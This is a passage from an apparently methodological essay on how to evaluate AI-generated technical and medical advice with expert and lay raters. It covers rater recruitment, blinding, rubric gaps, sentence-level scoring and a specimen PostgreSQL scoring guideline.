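For each OpenAI model, the owner chose the most relevant of five suggestions, or "none", and scored only the chosen one. RoBERTa and CodeBERT produced only one suggestion each, which gave the OpenAI models an advantage. If each suggestion had a 30 percent chance of being useful, five independent suggestions would include at least one useful one 83 percent of the time. Suggestions from the same model tend to resemble each other, so the real advantage was probably smaller. The owners also knew the answer when they chose, unlike an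 engineer during an outage.

The researchers also report the highest score that any OpenAI model received on each incident. Those scores average 3.52 for the correctness of root causes and 4.04 for mitigations, but each is for the best of up to 20 suggestions, picked by someone who already knew what had happened. To estimate how useful a model would be during an outage, evaluators should score its first suggestion or have an engineer who doesn't know the answer choose one.

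The study counted helpfulness as part of correctness, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A vague statement can be true but unhelpful, and one owner said that even incorrect suggestions could guide engineers towards the cause. A score of 3 could therefore mean "partly true" or "wrong, but about the right component". Asking about truth and usefulness separately would have distinguished the two.

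About half the owners did not respond. If the 25 who responded account for half of the 50 incidents, Davinci's mean of 2.88 for root causes could have been anywhere from 1.94 to 3.94 with the other half included. The true range is surely narrower, but owners curious about AI may have been more willing to take part. Missing owners probably affect the comparison between models less, since each owner who responded scored all six models.

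The sample also leaned towards serious, well-documented incidents. The researchers needed incidents with a recorded cause and a recorded mitigation. They took the mitigations from reviews, which Microsoft's engineers don't carry out for minor incidents. Some incident owners could not clearly remember what had happened only two months earlier. Interviewing owners within days of an incident, with its record open, would help.

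An owner may also favour the explanation they have already written down. If that explanation is wrong, they will mark down a model that finds the right one. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, faced a similar problem. They asked 27 researchers each to score eight GPT-4-generated versions of a literature review for a paper the researcher had written or knew well. The raters' knowledge helped one of them notice that a review described edits in an earlier study that had none. But versions worded more like the published review tended to get higher overall scores (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.59). The raters may have preferred what they were used to, or the published reviews may have been good examples to follow.

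Both studies had only one rater per case, so they can't show how closely two well-informed people would have agreed. A low score could come from a poor suggestion or a strict owner. When several engineers worked on an incident, asking two of them to score separately would help tell which.

### The follow-up with GPT-4

In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with newer models and essentially the same definition of correctness. They put up to 20 similar past incidents in GPT-4's prompt instead of training the model on them. They selected 28 incidents at random, and their 18 owners scored the suggested root causes.

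| Mean score (median) | GPT-3, trained on incidents | Text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.72 (1) | 1.69 (1) | 2.47 (2) | 2.13 (2) |
| Readability | 4.34 (5) | 4.47 (5) | 4.72 (5) | 4.59 (5) |

GPT-4 scored well above GPT-3 for correctness, but its 2.47 is lower than the 2.88 that owners had given Davinci a year earlier. One likely reason is that owners in the 2024 study may not have been able to choose among five suggestions, since the researchers don't mention that option. The incidents were also different, so the scores are not directly comparable. The means are slightly puzzling too, because no set of 28 whole-number scores can average 1.72, whereas all eight means are possible with 32.

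Most of the lowest scores went to incidents caused by another, linked incident. One owner commented that a fault in a dependency shouldn't count as a normal case for the affected service. Without these incidents, the average score rose to 2.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the link may make the incident descriptions inaccurate. The nominal owner may also have lacked first-hand knowledge, because another team had found the cause. Evaluators should find out who diagnosed the fault, rather than rely on the owner listed on the ticket, and exclude unsuitable cases before scoring begins.

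Researchers have since tested newer models on incidents without using owners as raters. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave eight models incidents drawn from 950 public reports and scored their answers on how closely they matched the published causes and fixes in wording and meaning. They caution that an answer can score well on such measures while naming the wrong cause. GPT-5.2's root causes scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4.1's on similarity of meaning for all five groups of services. Without judgements from people who know the incidents, it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 diagnosed them less well or only described the causes differently.

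Owners matter less when other evidence identifies the fault. *GALA* (2026) describes a method for grading reports on incidents whose faulty component, failure type and start time are already known. Automated graders compare each report with a reference based on those facts, using a checklist drawn partly from practitioners' input. An evaluator can create such cases by deliberately breaking a test system. These cases may be simpler than real outages, so it is still worth asking owners to rate reports on a sample of real ones.

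### Experts who know the project

Some raters know a system well without having handled the case in question. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, had used its own staff as reviewers in an earlier comparison. This time it recruited maintainers by cold email, paid them by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

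The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these (95 percent confidence interval roughly 54 to 80 percent). If they had reviewed only AI changes, all the rejections would have seemed to come from flaws in the AI changes. Evaluators of technical recommendations can make the same adjustment by mixing in advice that practitioners have already used successfully. Raters may recognise some of it, as METR acknowledges, so little-known cases work best.

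### Recruiting and screening

An eligibility rule should describe what raters must have done, because job titles vary too much between employers. For the database advice, it could require three years of running PostgreSQL servers for a business, some of it in the past year, and experience of recovering a server after a crash. For a question about the cause of one incident, the rater must have helped diagnose that incident. A rule written before recruitment begins is harder to relax when few people apply.

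The next step is to check that candidates meet the rule. Doctors and other licensed professionals often appear in a public register, while database administrators may have only a work history and references. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, relied partly on recruits' own reports of how well they knew motivational interviewing. Their 15 counselling experts scored 18 simulated counselling sessions.

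Eleven of those experts had at least ten years of experience, yet the reliability of a single expert's scores was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the fifth, which rated how the counsellor handled a client's reasons for not changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the experts had little to judge on that scale. The researchers had also decided against training the experts to apply the scales in the same way, and long experience alone doesn't make experts consistent.

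A qualifying test shows more directly whether candidates can find errors. The organisers take sound recommendations, plant errors in some of them and ask candidates which ones are safe to follow. The errors should resemble those that models make, such as a plausible command that destroys data or a missing warning. Leaving the other recommendations unaltered prevents candidates from passing by rejecting everything.

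A short test lets too many weak candidates through. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a candidate who judges 60 percent of texts correctly will pass 17 percent of the time. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, that candidate will pass only 5 percent of the time, while one who judges 90 percent correctly will pass 96 percent of the time. In *LongEval*, the crowd workers were about as accurate as the first candidate, and the freelance writers about as accurate as the second.

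People who built the model or wrote the study have an interest in the result and may recognise the model's output. It is best to exclude them, but a study in a small field may have to include them and disclose their role. Kiuchi and colleagues disclosed that their panel included some co-authors, though not the first or last author. They also labelled the versions of the AI counsellor Moon, Star and Sun to hide which one had produced each session. But each label stood for the same version throughout, so an expert who disliked the first Moon session could have carried that impression over to the next. Shuffling the labels for every case would have prevented this.

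Outside experts can also be biased, especially against AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers said how willing they were to accept changes without further explanation if the changes had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing when the change was AI-generated, and 21 were more willing. Responses did not differ significantly between experience groups. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records cases in which maintainers' only stated reason for rejecting a change was that it looked AI-generated.

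Raters should not know the source of each text, because their scores should depend on the text itself. Asking them afterwards to guess who wrote each text shows whether the blinding worked. It did not work in Krichevsky and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT and physicians.

Evaluators should record and publish each rater's speciality, qualifications and years of practice, as far as privacy allows. Readers can then see whether a "medical panel" consisted of specialists or trainees. Evaluators can also use the records to check whether one group scored more strictly than another, although with a small panel they can detect only large differences.

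Pay should reflect how long careful rating takes, which can be measured in a short pilot. Kiuchi and colleagues paid their outside experts 500 yen for each set of three sessions, which the experts had to score on several scales and comment on. If a set took half an hour, that would be 1,000 yen an hour. A fixed fee per text rewards raters for rushing, so an hourly rate is safer when they need to look things up.

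Non-experts should come from the intended readers. For the pg_wal advice, these are people who run a small business and look after their own server. Crowd workers who have never used a database may find the text harder to follow, and computing students may find it easier. The friends and relatives in Sorrentino and colleagues' tremor study were convenient to recruit, but people who know neurologists may not be typical of patients. An on-call engineer reads the text before solving the problem, whereas Microsoft's incident owners already knew the outcome, which may have made some suggestions easier to understand.

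### How one team used experts in practice

Recruiting suitable experts does not ensure that they will do the rating. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a team of three developers at a private US university for 12 weeks in 2025 as they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). The team asked teaching experts to score the chatbot's answers, but the work proved too tedious because the experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason.

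The developers then took over the scoring. They reasoned that three workshops with the experts had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used an automated grader, adjusting its instructions until its scores came closer to the experts' and their own. Szymanski and colleagues don't report how well the developers' scores matched the experts', so the developers' confidence may have been misplaced. The developers were also rating a system they had built. Having the experts score even a small random sample would have provided a check on their scores.

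The developers also focused less on criteria where most answers got perfect scores. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it could hide a rare, serious fault. If one answer in a hundred tells the reader to delete essential files, a question about data loss is still worth asking, even though nearly every answer will pass it.

Fatigue was a problem earlier in the project, when 18 experts wrote replies to a simulated lecturer as examples for the chatbot. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the questions became repetitive. In the workshops, some experts lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria, and one asked to see the criteria in advance. Short sessions, varied cases and a practice round would address some of these complaints.

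The experts took part partly for the pay, but also because they were curious about AI and trusted a project run by colleagues at their own university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Even so, one was uneasy about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might replace the people who supplied them. The study covers a single team that included its first author, so other organisations may have different experiences. They can still easily adopt its advice to tell experts, before they consent, whether their contributions will be used for evaluation, training or a released product.

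## Writing the scoring guidelines for accuracy

Raters use scoring guidelines to decide what to look for, how to mark it and what to do when they are unsure. Readers need the guidelines to understand what a score means, but researchers often leave them out of their papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analysed papers on long-form text generation from major language-technology conferences. Only about half included guidelines or justified the qualities they scored. The analysis counted papers that gave any information at all, so fewer than half probably gave enough to repeat the work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks. Papers often left out the raters' training and level of agreement, especially when the task was to evaluate a model.

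### What counts as accurate

The guidelines should require that an answer's statements are true, its advice is sound, and nothing vital is missing. Advice to move some database files to another disk may be sound, but if the answer doesn't say to stop the server first, the owner could damage the database.

Bologna and colleagues defined agreement with current medical knowledge. A correct answer had to draw on existing scientific evidence, express no more certainty than the evidence allowed, and contain no contradictions or logical flaws. They asked about missing risks in a separate question.

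Gaps in the definition of accuracy can change a study's result. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu et al., 2025) repeated an earlier evaluation in which two raters looked for factual errors in 300 definitions of scientific terms, written by three older models. The new raters saw the same definitions and instructions. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16 percent of one model's definitions, 33 percent of another's and 67 percent of the third's. In the repeat, the models were much closer together, at 57, 51 and 54 percent. The new raters found incomplete definitions hard to grade and wanted more detailed instructions on completeness. The original raters included study authors, who may have shared unwritten rules.

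### Scoring the whole answer or each sentence

A long answer can be mostly right but dangerously wrong in one place. Raters can score the whole answer or score each sentence separately. Bologna and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 questions that patients had asked a health app. Each question had an answer written by physicians, and the researchers added answers from GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024). Six other physicians, hired through a freelancing site at $25 an hour, rated the 300 answers for correctness, relevance to the question and whether they stated risks. Three of them rated each answer with both methods, at different times.

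For whole-answer scoring, the physicians chose one of five levels from "disagree" to "agree" for each quality. For sentence scoring, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, with each highlighted in the answer. The researchers later merged the five levels into three because the finer distinctions added variation but nothing useful.

| | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
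| Randolph's kappa, correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Randolph's kappa, relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| Randolph's kappa, stating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.27 |
| Same rating when repeated, correctness | 97% | 86% |
| Same rating when repeated, relevance | 86% | 64% |
| Same rating when repeated, stating risks | 47% | 67% |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Ease of following the instructions (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.56 |

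Each pair of kappas in the last column gives agreement on individual sentences and on whole answers. The researchers derived the ratings for whole answers from the sentence ratings. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as stating the risks if any sentence was about them.

Physicians can often check a factual claim on its own, which may be why sentence scoring suited correctness. Relevance depends on the rest of the answer, since a sentence of background can seem irrelevant until the next sentence uses it. The physicians agreed poorly about risks whether they scored sentences or whole answers. When each of them rated six answers a second time, they repeated their whole-answer rating for risks only 47 percent of the time, though this figure is rough because there were so few repeats. The definition may be part of the reason.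 Physicians had to judge whether the answer detailed all potential consequences, which no short answer can do, so each had to decide how much was enough.

Scoring answers sentence by sentence took almost twice as long as scoring whole answers. At 25 dollars an hour, three ratings of all 300 answers would cost about 1,500 dollars for whole answers and 2,900 dollars by sentence. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six, at about half the cost. The ratings from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with the ratings from all six.

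That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the three sentences were among the six. The two sets of ratings would correlate at about 0.7 even if the sentences in an answer had nothing in common. The researchers also drew the smaller samples from ratings they already had. A physician who scored only three sentences would still need to read the whole answer, so the real saving is probably less than half.

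Sampling sentences is reasonable for estimating a model's average accuracy, but it can't show that a particular answer is safe. If an answer has six sentences and one is wrong, a random sample of three will miss the error half the time.

### Does near-universal correctness flatter the kappa?

The physicians judged nearly everything correct when they scored by sentence. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

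| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correctness, by sentence | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, by sentence | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Stating risks, whole answer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Stating risks, by sentence | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The three sentence-based scores for correctness average 0.967. If the physicians had ignored the text and marked 96.7 percent of sentences "correct" at random, any two of them would have agreed 93.6 percent of the time (0.967 × 0.967 + 0.033 × 0.033 = 0.936). Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one third on a three-level scale, so it would have been (0.936 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.90, which is the value the study reports. For whole answers, the average is 0.877 and the same calculation gives 0.68, compared with a reported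 0.74.

The calculation is rough because it treats the average scores as shares of favourable labels, but it suggests that the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 could come entirely from the larger share of "correct" labels. The physicians may have been no better at agreeing on which sentences were wrong. Their labels still carried some information, since GPT-4 was rated significantly more correct than Llama when they scored individual sentences, but not when they scored whole answers.

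Fleiss's kappa would probably have been low here, as it was in *MARCH* (2025), a question-answering study whose raters almost always said "yes" when judging long answers. It would help to know how many sentences at least one physician marked wrong, and how many of those a second physician also marked wrong.

### What sentence scoring misses

The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they judged it sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that length biased the whole-answer scores. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Raters may have mistaken length for substance, in which case scoring by sentence is fairer.

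However, the whole-answer scores may have reflected a real fault. Short answers leave things out, and a rater who scores one sentence at a time has no sentence to mark down for an omission. The physicians' answers also scored only 0.03 for stating risks when judged as wholes, so the raters did find something missing. The study can't separate the effect of bias on the difference from the effect of omissions.

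Scoring sentences separately can also miss conflicts between them, as Bologna and colleagues acknowledge for dosages. Suppose an answer tells an adult to take a gram of paracetamol four times a day, then recommends a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Each sentence might pass on its own, but together they take the reader over the usual daily limit.

Raters can cover both gaps by scoring the sentences and then checking whether the whole answer is missing anything vital and whether any parts conflict. The study didn't test this combination, but the extra checks should take little time once a rater has read every sentence.

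### The scale, its anchors and severity

Raters agree more easily on whether an error exists than on how severe it is. In the study by Florescu and colleagues, raters first said whether a definition contained an error and, if they found one, rated its severity from 1 to 4. The researchers also gave the medical and physics definitions to pairs of raters from those fields.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Any error? | How severe? |
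|---|---|---|
| Original study, 300 definitions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Two psychology doctoral students, same 300 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Two medical students, 174 medical definitions | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| A physics student and a physicist, 42 physics definitions | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The raters with relevant training agreed more closely, but they rated different definitions from the other raters, so training may not fully explain the difference. The physics figures are especially sensitive to individual ratings because the two raters both found errors in 39 of the 42 definitions, both accepted two and split on one.

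The instructions contained two examples of errors: a definition that described a benign skin growth as cancer, and one that described a transformer as a type of cheese. Neither example came with a severity score, so raters had to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 3 meant. They later asked for clearer examples of each level. Such examples, called anchors, are most useful when they are close to the boundary between two levels, because raters don't need help scoring obvious errors.

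For technical recommendations, evaluators can define the severity of an error by what would happen to someone who followed the advice. A misnamed menu wastes a few minutes, while a command that deletes a database's write-ahead log may destroy the owner's records. Severity needs its own score, because an accuracy score of 3 out of 5 could mean several trivial errors or one disastrous one.

### Evidence and the "cannot judge" option

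Two experts who consult different sources may reach different verdicts, so the guidelines should say what raters may look up. Florescu and colleagues told raters to search the internet when they didn't know whether a definition was accurate, and both main raters sometimes did. Bologna and colleagues took the information in their guidelines from sources such as the Mayo Clinic and let raters consult the guidelines throughout the task.

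For the database advice, raters should mainly use the PostgreSQL manual for the version the owner runs. They can note the page they relied on so that a disputed mark is easier to check. They shouldn't consult a chatbot, since it might repeat the error they are looking for.

The manual can't show what filled this particular disk, so raters also need a "cannot judge" option for when they lack the knowledge or the facts to answer a question. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice written by models, allows "not applicable" on one of its three scores, but that option is for cases where the question doesn't arise.

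Without a "cannot judge" option, unsure raters tend to choose the middle of the scale, which makes their doubt look like a score of "partly right". Evaluators should count the "cannot judge" marks separately. A rater who gives many of them may have the wrong speciality. If many raters give them to the same text, the case description probably lacks a detail.

### Rubrics and the errors they miss

Instead of asking graders whether an answer is accurate overall, a rubric lists specific criteria, such as "warns the owner not to delete files in pg_wal by hand". Physicians wrote most of the criteria in HealthBench for individual conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a grader checks them one by one. A rubric makes scores easier to explain, but an answer loses no points for an error that no criterion covers.

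In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, answer questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then planted a single clinical error in each answer, such as a wrong dose, and left the rest unchanged. An automated grader scored both versions using the benchmark's own rubric.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty version scored higher | Pairs |
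|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 1,921 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 2,700 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 1,723 |

Many of the ties in HealthBench Professional probably occur because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the wrong response often scored higher. Among pairs that weren't tied, the original scored higher in 88 percent for the HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria, but in only 68 percent for those with the most.

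The planted errors were mostly serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two for each pair. In 80.3 percent of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The next table compares their answers with the rubric results for each type of error. It leaves out failures to ask for more information because HealthBench yielded only six.

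| Planted error | Answers with no relevant criterion | Original scored higher | Reviewers said care could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 24% | 73% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 45% | 61% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 47% | 57% | 94% |
| Too much urgency | 47% | 47% | 72% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 35% | 34% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 41% | 31% | 78% |
| Overgeneralised finding | 64% | 20% | 67% |
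| Wrong dose | 72% | 20% | 100% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 80% | 19% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 95% | 19% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 79% | 18% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold | 88% | 16% | 100% |

Every reviewer thought that the wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, yet these errors rarely lowered the score. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but would find it much harder to predict which of the many numbers in an answer will be wrong.

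Missing criteria are only part of the explanation. The rubrics had a relevant criterion for 65 percent of the omissions, but the original scored higher in only 34 percent of those pairs. The grader also contributed to the problem. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the original scored higher 31 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 as the grader and about 40 percent with either of two newer models. The errors in the experiment were artificial, and nobody had checked o3's original answers for real ones.

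The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69.2 percent of the time. They agreed on 84 percent of pairs when the error was a plainly wrong fact or instruction, but on only 36 percent when it was invented evidence, overconfidence, an extra diagnosis or too much urgency. One planted error was an invented registry study supporting a true statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to accept treatment. Guidelines can prevent some of these disputes by stating that an invented source counts as an error even when the claim it supports is true.

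Farrow and colleagues also tested which criteria help tell right answers from wrong ones. They used 195 hard questions from another dataset, MedHallu, which pairs each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. An automated system wrote about 29 criteria per question. The correct answer had a 0.792 chance of scoring higher than the wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the chance fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6 to 39 percent.

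Removing the fact-checking criteria, which made up 79 percent of the total, left only about six criteria per question, so part of that drop probably came from having a shorter list. Individually, 18.5 percent of the fact-checking criteria separated the correct answer from the wrong one, compared with 15 percent of the others. The system that wrote the criteria had also seen text from the research abstract behind the correct answer, an advantage rubric writers seldom have.

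A general criterion, such as "contains no factual errors", covers more possible errors but relies on the grader's own knowledge. With a general rubric, the same measure on the hard questions was 0.40 and 0.50 for two graders and 0.64 for the third, GPT-4.1. With specific criteria, it was between 0.74 and 0.79 for all three.

Farrow and colleagues then added a criterion for each type of error. Using the criterion for invented evidence, the grader caught 91 percent of the planted cases but also called 29 of 30 real, recent studies fictional. Using the criterion for wrong doses, it caught only 31 percent of the planted dose errors.

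A rubric therefore needs an open item for unforeseen errors, such as "Is anything else in this answer wrong or unsafe? Quote it." The results for general criteria suggest that a domain expert should answer this item, though Farrow and colleagues did not test one like it with human raters. The guidelines must also allow an answer to fail because of a serious error found this way. Otherwise the item would be just one criterion among a dozen, and an answer with a serious error could still get a high score.

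### Who should write the criteria

Experts, lay users and models write different criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Participants wrote criteria for answers to three questions in their field, first from the question alone and then after reading three models' answers. GPT-4o did the same task.

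One question was about a breakfast cereal and healthier alternatives. A dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20 percent of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10 percent of the values for fibre and protein. Lay users asked for high-fibre foods and price comparisons. GPT-4o required only that the answer include possible substitutes. A non-expert could check an answer against the dietitian's criterion using the label on the box. An answer could meet GPT-4o's criterion even if it suggested a cereal with more sugar than the original.

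Lay users paid more attention to layout, diagrams, short answers and reasons for the advice, most of which belong in a readability score. GPT-4o's criteria largely restated the question, but only they required an explanation to suit the student's school year. The dietitians often wanted the output to include questions about missing facts, such as the person's medication.

The study concludes that experts wrote more criteria than lay users. This holds in nutrition, where experts finished with 26 and lay users with 21, but not in mathematics, where teachers finished with 19 and lay users with 20. The groups differed more clearly in what their criteria covered. All five teachers wrote criteria about accuracy before they saw any answers, compared with one of the lay users.

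Reading the models' answers helped experts notice gaps, such as a missing note about allergens, but it also drew people towards whatever the answers mentioned. Some lay users, and GPT-4o, added a criterion about staying hydrated after an answer mentioned it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving experts before any answers exist, so that their criteria reflect their field's standards. Evaluators can then add criteria after a pilot and label them as later additions. The study didn't test whether anyone's criteria caught errors, and the HealthBench results show that physicians' lists can still miss many errors.

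### Hiding the source, varying the order and running a pilot

Evaluators should hide the source of each text by removing model names, greetings and phrases such as "as an AI", and by putting every text in the same font and layout. They shouldn't rewrite the text, because raters would then be scoring the editor's work. Length is harder to hide. Bologna and colleagues told both models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer, but the models still wrote more on average.

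The order of the texts should differ from rater to rater, so that the same answers don't always come last, when raters are tired. Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions for each physician and alternated between blocks of whole-answer and sentence scoring, which kept practice from favouring one method. They put all three answers to a question in the same batch to spare the physicians from switching topics. Grouping the answers makes it easier to compare models, but it can also cause the contrast effect seen with the therapists' replies. If the aim is to learn whether an answer is good enough to use, spreading the answers to a question across batches is safer.

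A pilot shows where the guidelines are unclear while mistakes are still easy to fix. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, two raters separately score the same ten responses, then discuss any scores that differ by two or more points on a four-point scale. The instructions stress that the round is not a test of the raters. They also require a written reason for the lowest and highest scores but not for those in between, which makes a middle score the easiest to give. For accuracy, it would be better to require a reason for every mark that reports an error.

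A team can also repeat the pilot. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment advice, domain experts revised a draft guideline with anchor examples. Two people then labelled a pilot set independently, and the team refined the guideline and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. On the main set, the pair's weighted kappas were 0.75 and 0.71 for two qualities. Two other annotators then used the finished guideline on 30 cases and reached agreement of 0.90 and 0.78. New annotators are a useful check because the original pair may have agreed through long discussion rather than because the guideline was clear.

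Pressure on raters to agree can make accuracy scores worse, because the person who disagrees may be the only one who has spotted an error. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of illustrated educational explanations, 20 raters completed a pilot on five explanations, and those who agreed too little with the group received extra feedback. Evaluators can guard against losing correct objections by planting a few known errors in the pilot and checking who finds them. They should also keep the pilot texts out of the final results, since raters have already discussed them. Experts will still disagree on some texts in the main round, so the team should decide in advance how to resolve those disagreements.

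### A specimen guideline

The following guideline is for database administrators who judge advice about a PostgreSQL server that stopped because its disk was full. They receive the owner's question, the error message and the PostgreSQL version.

> 1. Read the question and the whole answer before you mark anything. You may consult the PostgreSQL manual for the owner's version. Do not use a chatbot or try to work out who wrote the answer.
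> 2. Mark each sentence "sound", "wrong" or "cannot judge". If any part is wrong, mark the sentence "wrong" and quote that part. An invented source counts as wrong.
> 3. For each "wrong" sentence, rate the worst likely result of relying on it. "Minor" means wasted time, such as looking for a misnamed menu. "Serious" means harm that the owner can undo, such as a setting that keeps the server from starting. "Severe" means harm that the owner may be unable to undo, such as lost data.
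> 4. Check whether the answer tells the owner (a) never to delete files in pg_wal by hand, (b) to copy the database files somewhere safe before changing them, and (c) to find out why the disk filled up.
> 5. Note any parts of the answer that contradict each other.
> 6. Note anything else that is wrong, unsafe or missing, even if no rule here mentions it.
> 7. Fail the answer if it contains a severe error or lacks warning (a). Do not average the sentence marks.

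An administrator might mark the answer about pg_wal as follows.

| Part of the answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is full | Sound | The error message mentions a full disk |
| Old log files in pg_wal used the space and are no longer needed | Wrong, severe | The server needs the log to repair its data after a crash; whether these files filled the disk is impossible to tell from the question |
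| Delete everything in the folder and restart | Wrong, severe | The owner could lose data for good |
| Schedule a weekly job to empty the folder | Wrong, severe | The job would repeat the damage on a healthy server |
| Warnings | All three missing | The answer recommends the very thing that warning (a) forbids |
| Conflicts | None | The sentences are consistent with one another |
| Anything else | One omission | The owner should check what is using the space before deleting anything |
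| Result | Fail | Severe errors, and no warning (a) |

The rule against averaging matters most for long answers. If this answer had 16 more sentences of harmless advice about disk maintenance, 17 of its 20 sentences would be sound. Averaging would give it a score of 85 percent, even though an owner who followed it could still lose the shop's orders.

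## Scoring readability separately

The specimen guideline covers only accuracy. Suppose administrators also scored how well the advice was written, and the evaluators averaged the two scores. The pg_wal advice might get 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for readability, while an accurate answer full of unexplained jargon might get 5 and 1. Both would average 3, although nobody should show the owner the first answer and the second only needs rewriting.

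Clear writing can also make a wrong answer more dangerous. If the answer wrongly says to delete files, an owner who understands it will delete them, whereas one who can't follow it may give up and call someone.

### How one quality colours the score for another

Even when raters score accuracy and readability separately, one score can influence the other. A rater who likes a text may score everything about it highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. Smooth prose can make a claim seem true, and an expert who spots a mistake may mark down the prose as well. Fluency may help explain why lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most low-accuracy medical answers.

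In *ReLay* (2026), Chan, Han and colleagues had 50 people without medical training rate summaries of medical research. Four of the ratings covered qualities meant to be distinct, such as how well the summary explained unfamiliar ideas and how well it focused on what mattered to the reader. These ratings correlated at 0.72 for summaries written by experts and 0.80 for summaries that a model had personalised. Some of the correlation may reflect the summaries themselves, since a summary that suits a reader in one way may suit them in others. The correlation alone can't show how much comes from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each rating.

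Raters can score readability separately from useful information when the difference is obvious. *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of BART, an older summarisation model, on 60 documents. The version trained on news articles scored highest for readability, at 4.13 out of 5, but only 2.27 for useful information. A version trained on mixed documents scored 4.06 for readability and 3.76 for useful information. The raters were three of the researchers, and they had read a human summary of each document first, which probably made missing information easy to notice. A non-expert, such as a shop owner reading about pg_wal, has no similar reference to compare the advice with.

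### Dividing the questions between raters

When domain experts score accuracy and intended readers score readability, neither group should see the other's scores. Evaluators give the experts the case details and the accuracy guidelines. They give the readers only what a real reader would have, and don't ask them whether the advice is true. They then report the two results side by side. Evaluators who can recruit only one group can at least collect the two scores in separate sessions, with the texts in a different order.

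*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) divided the questions this way for a Dutch diary app that gives lifestyle advice to people affected by cancer. Six specialists from a cancer information service judged whether the general advice was correct. Nineteen users judged whether the answer fitted their situation and whether they would follow it. Both groups rated tone and length. Users gave the tone 4.32 out of 5 and specialists gave it 3.73, but the groups rated different sets of answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

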